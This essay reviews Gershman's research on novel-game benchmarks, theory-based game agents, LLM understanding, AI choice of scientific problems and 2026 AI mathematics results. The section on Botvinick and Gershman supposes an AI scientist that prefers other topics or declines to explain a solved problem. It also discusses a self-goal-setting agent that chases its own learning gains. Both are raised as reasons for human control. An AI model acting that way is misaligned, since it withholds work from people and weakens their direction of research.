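Programming tests come with a manual. In most new situations people have to find out the rules for themselves, and Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, propose to test machines on that. The group includes Gershman, Tenenbaum and François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning. They define a world model as an agent's internal representation of an environment, including its rules, objects and causes. Building and revising one through interaction is "world model induction", which they describe with a layered version of Bayes' rule:

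P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × P(Ω₂ | Ω₃) × …

Here, e is what the player has observed, Ω₁ is a model of this particular game, and Ω₂, Ω₃ and so on are increasingly abstract kinds of knowledge. Someone who learns what a mushroom does in the first level of Super Mario expects it to do the same in the second. More general knowledge about jumping and falling carries over to other games of the same type. These abstract layers act as a prior, so the player needs only a few observations to find a good model. People also choose their observations well, by trying things that help them decide between competing ideas.

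A novel game in this sense has rules, object properties or goals that are hidden or change, and the player has limited time to discover them. New colors or a new level don't make a game novel. Ying and colleagues complain that most game benchmarks let a program practice for millions of steps and then report only its final score, which makes it hard to tell how quickly the program learned.

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), again including Gershman and Tenenbaum, built a large, related test. They collected about 7,500 popular games from Apple's App Store and the Steam store, kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, and used an LLM to judge which ones they could adapt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a simplified version of each game from a description. Automatic tests caught bugs, and a person played the game and asked for changes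 until it worked. A game took about half an hour to make. The first set has 100 games, and the team keeps 90 of them private to limit contamination.

The team recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes apiece. Seven models played the same games for the same amount of game time. Because the models were too slow to play live, the software paused the game every second, showed the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and asked for its next moves. The score for each game is

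100 × (model's score / median human score),

with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10,000. The overall result is the geometric mean, which multiplies all 100 scores together and takes the hundredth root.

The best model had a geometric mean score of 8.5, where 100 is the human median. The models fell well short of people, but the size of the gap depends partly on how the scoring treats complete failure. They made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games and usually scored between 10 and 30 on the others, so 8.5 doesn't represent their typical performance on a game. A model that scored 30 on 65 games and the minimum of 1 on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of about 9, although its ordinary average would be about 20. If the minimum were 0.1, the geometric mean would drop to about 4.

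The models did worst on games that three human raters had marked as demanding memory, planning or learning how the game works. Slow reactions don't explain much of this, since the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. The models also often took over 20 minutes to play a game that people finished in two.

These games are less novel than the 2025 proposal requires. They are versions of popular games, and the models get a description of each. A two-minute score also reflects eyesight, timing and years of experience with similar apps, as well as learning. The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the figure of 8.5 can't be used to judge the models of late 2026.

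### Agents that write down the rules

Gershman has also helped to build agents designed to learn games quickly. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) described the first, EMPA, in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, which *Philosophical Transactions A* published in 2026. EMPA addresses the slow learning that the Frostbite challenge exposed.

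EMPA learns a game by inferring a theory of its rules. Each possible theory specifies what each type of object does, what happens when two objects touch, and what counts as winning. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to favor the theories that best explain its observations. To learn more, it generates goals such as touching an object whose effect is still unknown. To win, it simulates the game under its current theory and picks a promising plan. On 90 simple Atari-style games, it learned about as efficiently as people did, within minutes of play, and it used no LLM.

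That is a remarkable match, but EMPA started with a lot of help. It received a list of objects and positions instead of a raw image, and its language for theories suited the kind of games it played. Gershman and Tenenbaum co-wrote both the EMPA paper and the 2025 proposal, which makes a similar point in describing the games in such tests as relatively simple. EMPA shows how much a learner can gain from the right inductive bias, but not where a machine would get one for games its designers hadn't foreseen.

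In *Synthesizing World Models for Bilevel Planning*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) loosen this restriction by using an LLM. Their agent, TheoryCoder, watches what happens during play, and the LLM writes a Python program that predicts the effect of each action. The agent first makes a rough plan from general steps such as "move to", then uses the program to find the individual moves for each step. It solved a range of grid-based puzzle games on which LLMs did poorly when they wrote a strategy directly. The researchers mainly compared it with other programs, not with people, so the results don't show that it learns at a human-like speed. They also supplied the general steps by hand, and a newer working paper from the Gershman Lab is about learning them.

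In TheoryCoder, the LLM proposes rules and a separate planner decides what to do, much as in Tenenbaum's hybrid systems. But the LLM can write useful Python only because it was trained on an enormous amount of existing code, using the same next-token prediction that Han and colleagues want to replace. Gershman has co-authored work on both approaches, which suggests that he is exploring several routes to flexible learning without committing to one.

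### ARC and "general" intelligence

On September 28, 2025, Gershman (2025) wrote on Bluesky about a panel he had joined at an ARC event the day before. He was "quite surprised" by the conception of "general" intelligence there and its relation to human intelligence and the ARC benchmarks. The post doesn't describe that conception, so it doesn't show that he rejects the ARC tests.

The GameStore paper gives a better idea of a view he has endorsed. Ying and colleagues measure generality by the games people would invent and enjoy, rather than by every task a computer could pose, most of which would make games nobody wants to play. On this view, a machine has human-like general intelligence if it can learn the range of things people can learn, with similar time and experience.

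ARC-AGI-3, the latest ARC test, comes close to the 2025 proposal. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people, so an agent that relies on long trial and error scores low. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored under 1%.

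By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The setup is the software that relays the game to the model and the model's moves to the game. Astra's two scores differ by about 30 points, so the result depends heavily on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

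These scores are strong evidence that LLM-based systems can now work out unfamiliar rules in a modest number of moves. The low scores of early 2026 did not mean that such systems couldn't do this at all. Astra with its adapted setup learns about as efficiently as people when efficiency is measured only by actions per game.

However, counting actions leaves out how much thinking a player does and how much experience it already has. In a turn-based game, nothing happens until the player moves, so a model can do a huge amount of computation before each move without losing points. People bring years of play to a new game, and an LLM brings its training on an enormous amount of text. Its developers may also have trained it on similar games after the test came out. A fair comparison of learning efficiency would have to include that training, and on that measure people are still far ahead.

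## Machine understanding and the choice of scientific problems

Suppose a language model proves a famous theorem, a computer checks every step, and no mathematician can follow the argument. This case raises separate questions about whether the model understands the proof, whether any person does, and who decided that the theorem was worth proving. A model could give people insight without understanding anything itself, as a telescope does. It could also understand everything and still work only on problems that people chose.

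Gershman has written much more about human understanding and the choice of problems than about whether LLMs understand anything. No title on the Gershman Lab's publication list since 2020 is about that question, but he took part in a debate where others answered it.

### Whether language models understand

In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), four groups of scientists gave their views on using LLMs in research and then replied to each other. The linguist Emily Bender, with Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, took the most skeptical position. They hold that an LLM models only how word forms are distributed in text, not the information a reader gets from it. In their view, people see meaning in the output because they can't help interpreting fluent language.

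The claim draws on a 2020 paper in which Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus tapping an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus learns to imitate the messages it intercepts, though it has never seen anything on land. When an islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never connected the words to things.

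Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, respond to the wider habit of dismissing LLMs as "just" something simple. If an LLM is just a next-token predictor, they write, then people are "just next-child producers", since evolution selected them for reproduction. A simple target can produce a complicated system. A network can predict what people will write more easily if it models what they want, so it may acquire something like human goals. They answer the "just a machine" objection by arguing that it is unhelpful to define cognition as exclusively human, and note that researchers gained a lot by dropping such restrictions for animals.

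These are good replies to anyone who infers from the training target alone that LLMs don't think. They don't refute Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning, which Hussain and colleagues explicitly set aside as a more substantial position. They also give no positive reason to believe that LLMs think.

The claim that a text-only model is "a model of word forms" is plainly true if it describes what the model learns from. If it means that the network represents nothing except word statistics, researchers can test it with probes and interventions like those of Saanum and colleagues.

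Bender's group also predicted that LLMs would be less effective than specialized tools for most scientific tasks. That prediction has done badly in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The title mocks "stochastic parrots", a term for LLMs that Bender and her co-authors coined in 2021. Bender could answer that form alone should get furthest in mathematics, since a program can check a proof without knowing what any symbol refers to. This answer protects the claim about meaning but makes it less useful for predicting what LLMs can do.

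A few of Gershman's remarks in the debate bear indirectly on the question. He and Botvinick write that AI may someday represent parts of nature that people can't, and that machines might have their own knowledge or values. They also write that people, unlike AI systems, have a point of view. They don't say in these remarks what an LLM would need to understand something, so the remarks don't place Gershman on either side.

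### What Botvinick and Gershman reserve for people

Botvinick and Gershman welcome the prospect of AI doing much of the work of science, perhaps including the invention of hypotheses. But they want people to keep control of its direction, however capable AI becomes. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Scientists have to judge which problems are interesting, significant and timely.
2. These judgments depend partly on cultural and moral commitments, which change over time.
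3. People are the moral agents involved, so they should govern how the commitments change.
4. People should therefore decide what science works on.

The history they cite supports the second premise well. Scientists no longer treat homosexuality as a disorder or study genetics through the lens of eugenics, and Western climatologists now pay attention to regions they used to neglect. But these cases also show human judgment going badly wrong, so the argument has to be that people have a right to choose, whether or not they choose better.

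Botvinick and Gershman distinguish an AI that matches people's present values from one that governs how those values develop. A system that had perfectly matched the prevailing values of 1920 and had chosen research topics ever since might have kept eugenics going for decades after people would have dropped it. This is the best part of their case, although it is an argument against locking in any set of values, including a committee's.

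Their other argument rests on the premise that the purpose of basic science is human understanding. A system that predicted nature accurately without explaining it might satisfy engineers, but it would not serve this purpose. Someone who wants only cures and reactors could reject the premise, and no experiment would prove them wrong. The argument also restricts AI less than it first appears to, because an AI could make a discovery by itself and then teach people the result.

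They trace both arguments to the "subjective limit", the idea that nobody can automate a human point of view because it is inherently subjective. For this they cite only a 2023 essay by Botvinick. The idea has at least two readings. It could mean that no machine can occupy a particular person's perspective, but no other person can either, and scientists often let colleagues choose problems. Or it could mean that machines can't have any perspective of their own, a large claim about minds that needs an argument and is hard to reconcile with their remark that machines might have their own values. The conclusion doesn't depend on either reading, because if science exists to serve people's knowledge and values, people have a reason to direct it even if machines have points of view too.

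The cognitive scientist Eric Schulz and five colleagues, who liken LLMs to research assistants, reject the restriction. They ask why anyone should hold back a system that has repeatedly chosen fruitful topics, as long as it follows ethical and legal rules. Choosing topics is hard, and scientists often can't tell in advance which will be fruitful. But somebody has to decide what counts as fruitful. If people judge the system's record, they still exercise much of the control that Botvinick and Gershman want, though after the fact. Letting the system judge its own record would again raise the worry about who governs the standards.

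Later in the same paper, Botvinick and Gershman respond with an argument about accountability. They argue that only people now control their own actions and voluntarily submit to rules about them, and that treating an AI as a genuine collaborator would mean granting it personhood. They don't want an AI scientist to say that it would rather study something else, or that it has solved a problem but doesn't want to explain the answer.

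This is a reasonable objection to calling an LLM a colleague, but it doesn't fully answer the question about a system with a good record. A laboratory could let a program choose its next project without treating the program as a person, and the head of the laboratory would still be accountable for the decision. The response does make clear that the limit they propose is moral and legal, so better technology can't refute it, though respecting the limit could mean giving up more as technology improves.

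### The easy and hard problems

The PNAS argument is about who should choose scientific problems. In *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024; published in *Philosophical Transactions A* in 2026), Battleday and Gershman ask whether AI can choose them. In their "easy problem", scientists specify an input, an output and a way to score the output, and an algorithm searches for a good solution. The search may be extremely difficult, and the problem is "easy" only in that everyone knows what would count as success. The "hard problem" is to come up with such a specification.

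They argue that scientists pose a problem by deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it has to satisfy. Scientists rarely get both right at once. They revise the problem when they find a contradiction or a surprising result, so they pose it and solve it at the same time.

The discovery of oxygen is one of their cases. Eighteenth-century chemists knew that lead gets heavier when slowly heated. This was awkward for the accepted theory, on which a heated metal loses a substance called phlogiston and leaves behind a powder, its calx. In the 1980s Donald Rose and Pat Langley wrote a program, STAHLp, to model how chemists might have resolved the conflict. It started from two beliefs about mercury:

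mercury = calx + phlogiston

calx = mercury + oxygen

Replacing "mercury" in the second line with its composition in the first gives

calx = calx + phlogiston + oxygen,

which can't be right, because the calx would contain itself and two other things. STAHLp traces the error back to the starting beliefs and looks for the change that disturbs the fewest others. It adds oxygen to the mercury side of the first line. Once phlogiston is gone as well, mercury and oxygen combine to make calx, which agrees with the second line.

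Rose and Langley gave STAHLp two relevant facts, written in terms that already contained the answer. Antoine Lavoisier's task was much harder. Most chemists on the European continent didn't think that air could take part in chemical combinations, so they couldn't have considered the statement "calx = mercury + oxygen". Lavoisier had to count air as a chemical substance before its volume became relevant data. Chemists had routinely weighed solids and liquids but not the surrounding air, and many believed that matter could dissipate into nothing. He had to make theories answerable to a new test, whether the total weight before a reaction equaled the total weight after it. He also had to work from many conflicting observations, including poor evidence that metals other than lead gained weight.

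Battleday and Gershman find the same pattern in newer systems. AI Feynman, which recovers physical laws from tables of numbers, could find Newton's law of gravitation because its designers supplied columns for the masses, the positions and the gravitational constant. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape of a folded protein, but its designers made the problem tractable by dropping the original question of how the protein folds. This let them use extensive data on related proteins that contains little information about the folding process.

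Battleday and Gershman concluded that the hard problem was beyond the discovery algorithms of 2024 because it requires continual revision of concepts under vague constraints. An algorithm can't start looking for patterns until someone has specified which ones matter, and scientists decide that partly by taste, which they learn from advisers and colleagues. The AI Scientist, a system of LLMs that proposed machine-learning experiments, ran them and wrote them up, came closest to being an exception. Its ideas were mostly modest changes, such as adding a component to a network, but Battleday and Gershman left open what its successors might do.

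The case studies show convincingly that people had done the conceptual work for these programs, but they are weaker evidence about what LLMs can do. LLMs are trained on text about Lavoisier, so asking one to rediscover oxygen would prove little. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before the discovery. It's also unclear that models can't be optimized for taste. Developers could train a model to predict which questions scientists will find important, which would turn part of the hard problem into an easy one. The model would still fall short of people like Lavoisier, because it would learn today's taste and they changed the taste of their time.

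Later work gives some support to this worry. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 12 leading models from four providers tended to produce similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. Bender's group had warned in the PNAS debate that LLMs might keep offering the same solutions. Similar hypotheses can still be good, and scientists who trained together also think alike. But a field that relied on a few models for its questions could explore fewer questions.

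### An agent that sets its own goals

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) later proposed a way for a machine to choose its own goals. A learning system normally improves at an objective that someone else has set, such as winning a game, but people also invent objectives. A subjective function is a higher-level objective that an agent uses to choose its goals. It depends on the agent's own internal state, so two agents in the same situation can choose different goals.

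His example is expected prediction error. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its current goal and 0 otherwise. The value V of a situation s is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. The agent doesn't know V and has only an estimate, V̂. At each step, its prediction error is

δ_t = R(s_t) + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t),

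where R is the reward. The error is positive when things go better than the agent expected. The subjective function U adds up the errors the agent can expect in pursuing a goal:

U(s) = E[δ_0 + γδ_1 + γ²δ_2 + …] = V(s) − V̂(s).

The second equality holds if the estimate stays fixed during the calculation. Each later estimate then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving the true value minus the agent's first estimate. An agent that maximizes U therefore looks for goals that will turn out better than it expects.

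Take an agent with γ = 0.9 whose run ends when it reaches a goal:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar exit, one step away | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| New exit, three steps away, which it underrates | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Locked door it knows it can't open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locked door it expects to open | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

An agent that chose goals by value alone would always go to the familiar exit, whereas one that uses U picks the new exit. As it learns the route, its estimate rises to 0.73, U falls to zero, and it moves on to another goal. Gershman argues that this would produce open-ended learning, because the agent would keep choosing goals that are neither too easy nor too hard. The agent also gains nothing by declaring everything rewarding, since it would then expect the rewards and get no pleasant surprises. In a more general version, the agent also gives some weight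 to value, so it still prefers better outcomes once it has nothing left to learn.

He connects the idea to several findings about people. In one experiment, researchers asked young children to fetch a pencil from a wall, and most took one within easy reach. When the researchers suggested making a game of it, the children preferred pencils they had to jump for, which is a less efficient way to get a pencil but can teach them how high they can jump.

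These findings fit the theory, but other theories of curiosity also predict that people like tasks at which they are improving. The theory also leaves open how an agent could predict which goals will pleasantly surprise it, since an agent that knew V could just correct its estimate. Gershman acknowledges that the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm, and he leaves to future work whether it scales to many possible goals.

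The paper is in slight tension with his PNAS argument, in which he and Botvinick disliked the thought of an AI that would rather study another problem. In this paper, he asks how to give artificial systems the human ability to invent goals, without discussing who should control the result. The two positions are compatible, since the PNAS argument was about what people should allow. An agent that followed U would also choose whatever it was about to get better at, whether or not that mattered to people, which is a reason to keep people in charge of it.

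The claim that nobody can automate a point of view is harder to defend. The goals of Gershman's agent depend on its own expectations, so it has a point of view in at least a thin, functional sense. Anyone who defends the subjective limit as a fact about machines has to explain what this kind of subjectivity lacks.

### The mathematics of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dent (2026) writes in *OpenAI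 just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

In Battleday and Gershman's terms, these were easy problems, because people had already stated them and a proof either works or doesn't. The same is true of the biggest results of November. Bernhard Riemann stated the original form of his hypothesis in 1859. Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP differ, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, dates from the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day. These results don't show that AI can't choose good problems, because solving a given list of problems doesn't test that ability.

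The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture makes the distinction less clear. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that checking a few symbols can reveal an error. She wrote this within a day of the release, so mathematicians may still find codes closer to this one in earlier work.

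Battleday and Gershman described easy problems as those that need no conceptual breakthrough. They also criticized programs like STAHLp because their designers supplied the basic concepts of the final theory. Nobody gave OpenAI's model this code, and it apparently invented an important new concept while working on a question that people had posed. Their hard problem therefore involves two abilities, inventing concepts and deciding what to work on, and a system could have one without the other. The October results are strong evidence that AI has some of the first ability, at least in mathematics, but they provide almost no evidence about the second.

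AI can also influence the choice of problems without making it. Three computer scientists who had heard rumors of an AI proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). People made that decision, but AI had changed which work was timely, and Botvinick and Gershman want people to keep making judgments about timeliness. The people who decided what to give the model also worked with a single company, a much narrower group than the research communities whose deliberations are described in the PNAS argument.

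The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 200 days to read at one line per second without sleep. A computer can certify that such a theorem is true even when nobody knows why it is true. Many mathematicians would agree with Botvinick and Gershman that this leaves the work unfinished. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

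Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. When she asked the AI model Astra what one component of the proof achieves, it assembled a reasonable answer from claims scattered across the paper. She expected that people could learn a lot from the proofs. If they do, AI will probably have done much of the explaining as well as the proving, which is consistent with Botvinick and Gershman's argument.
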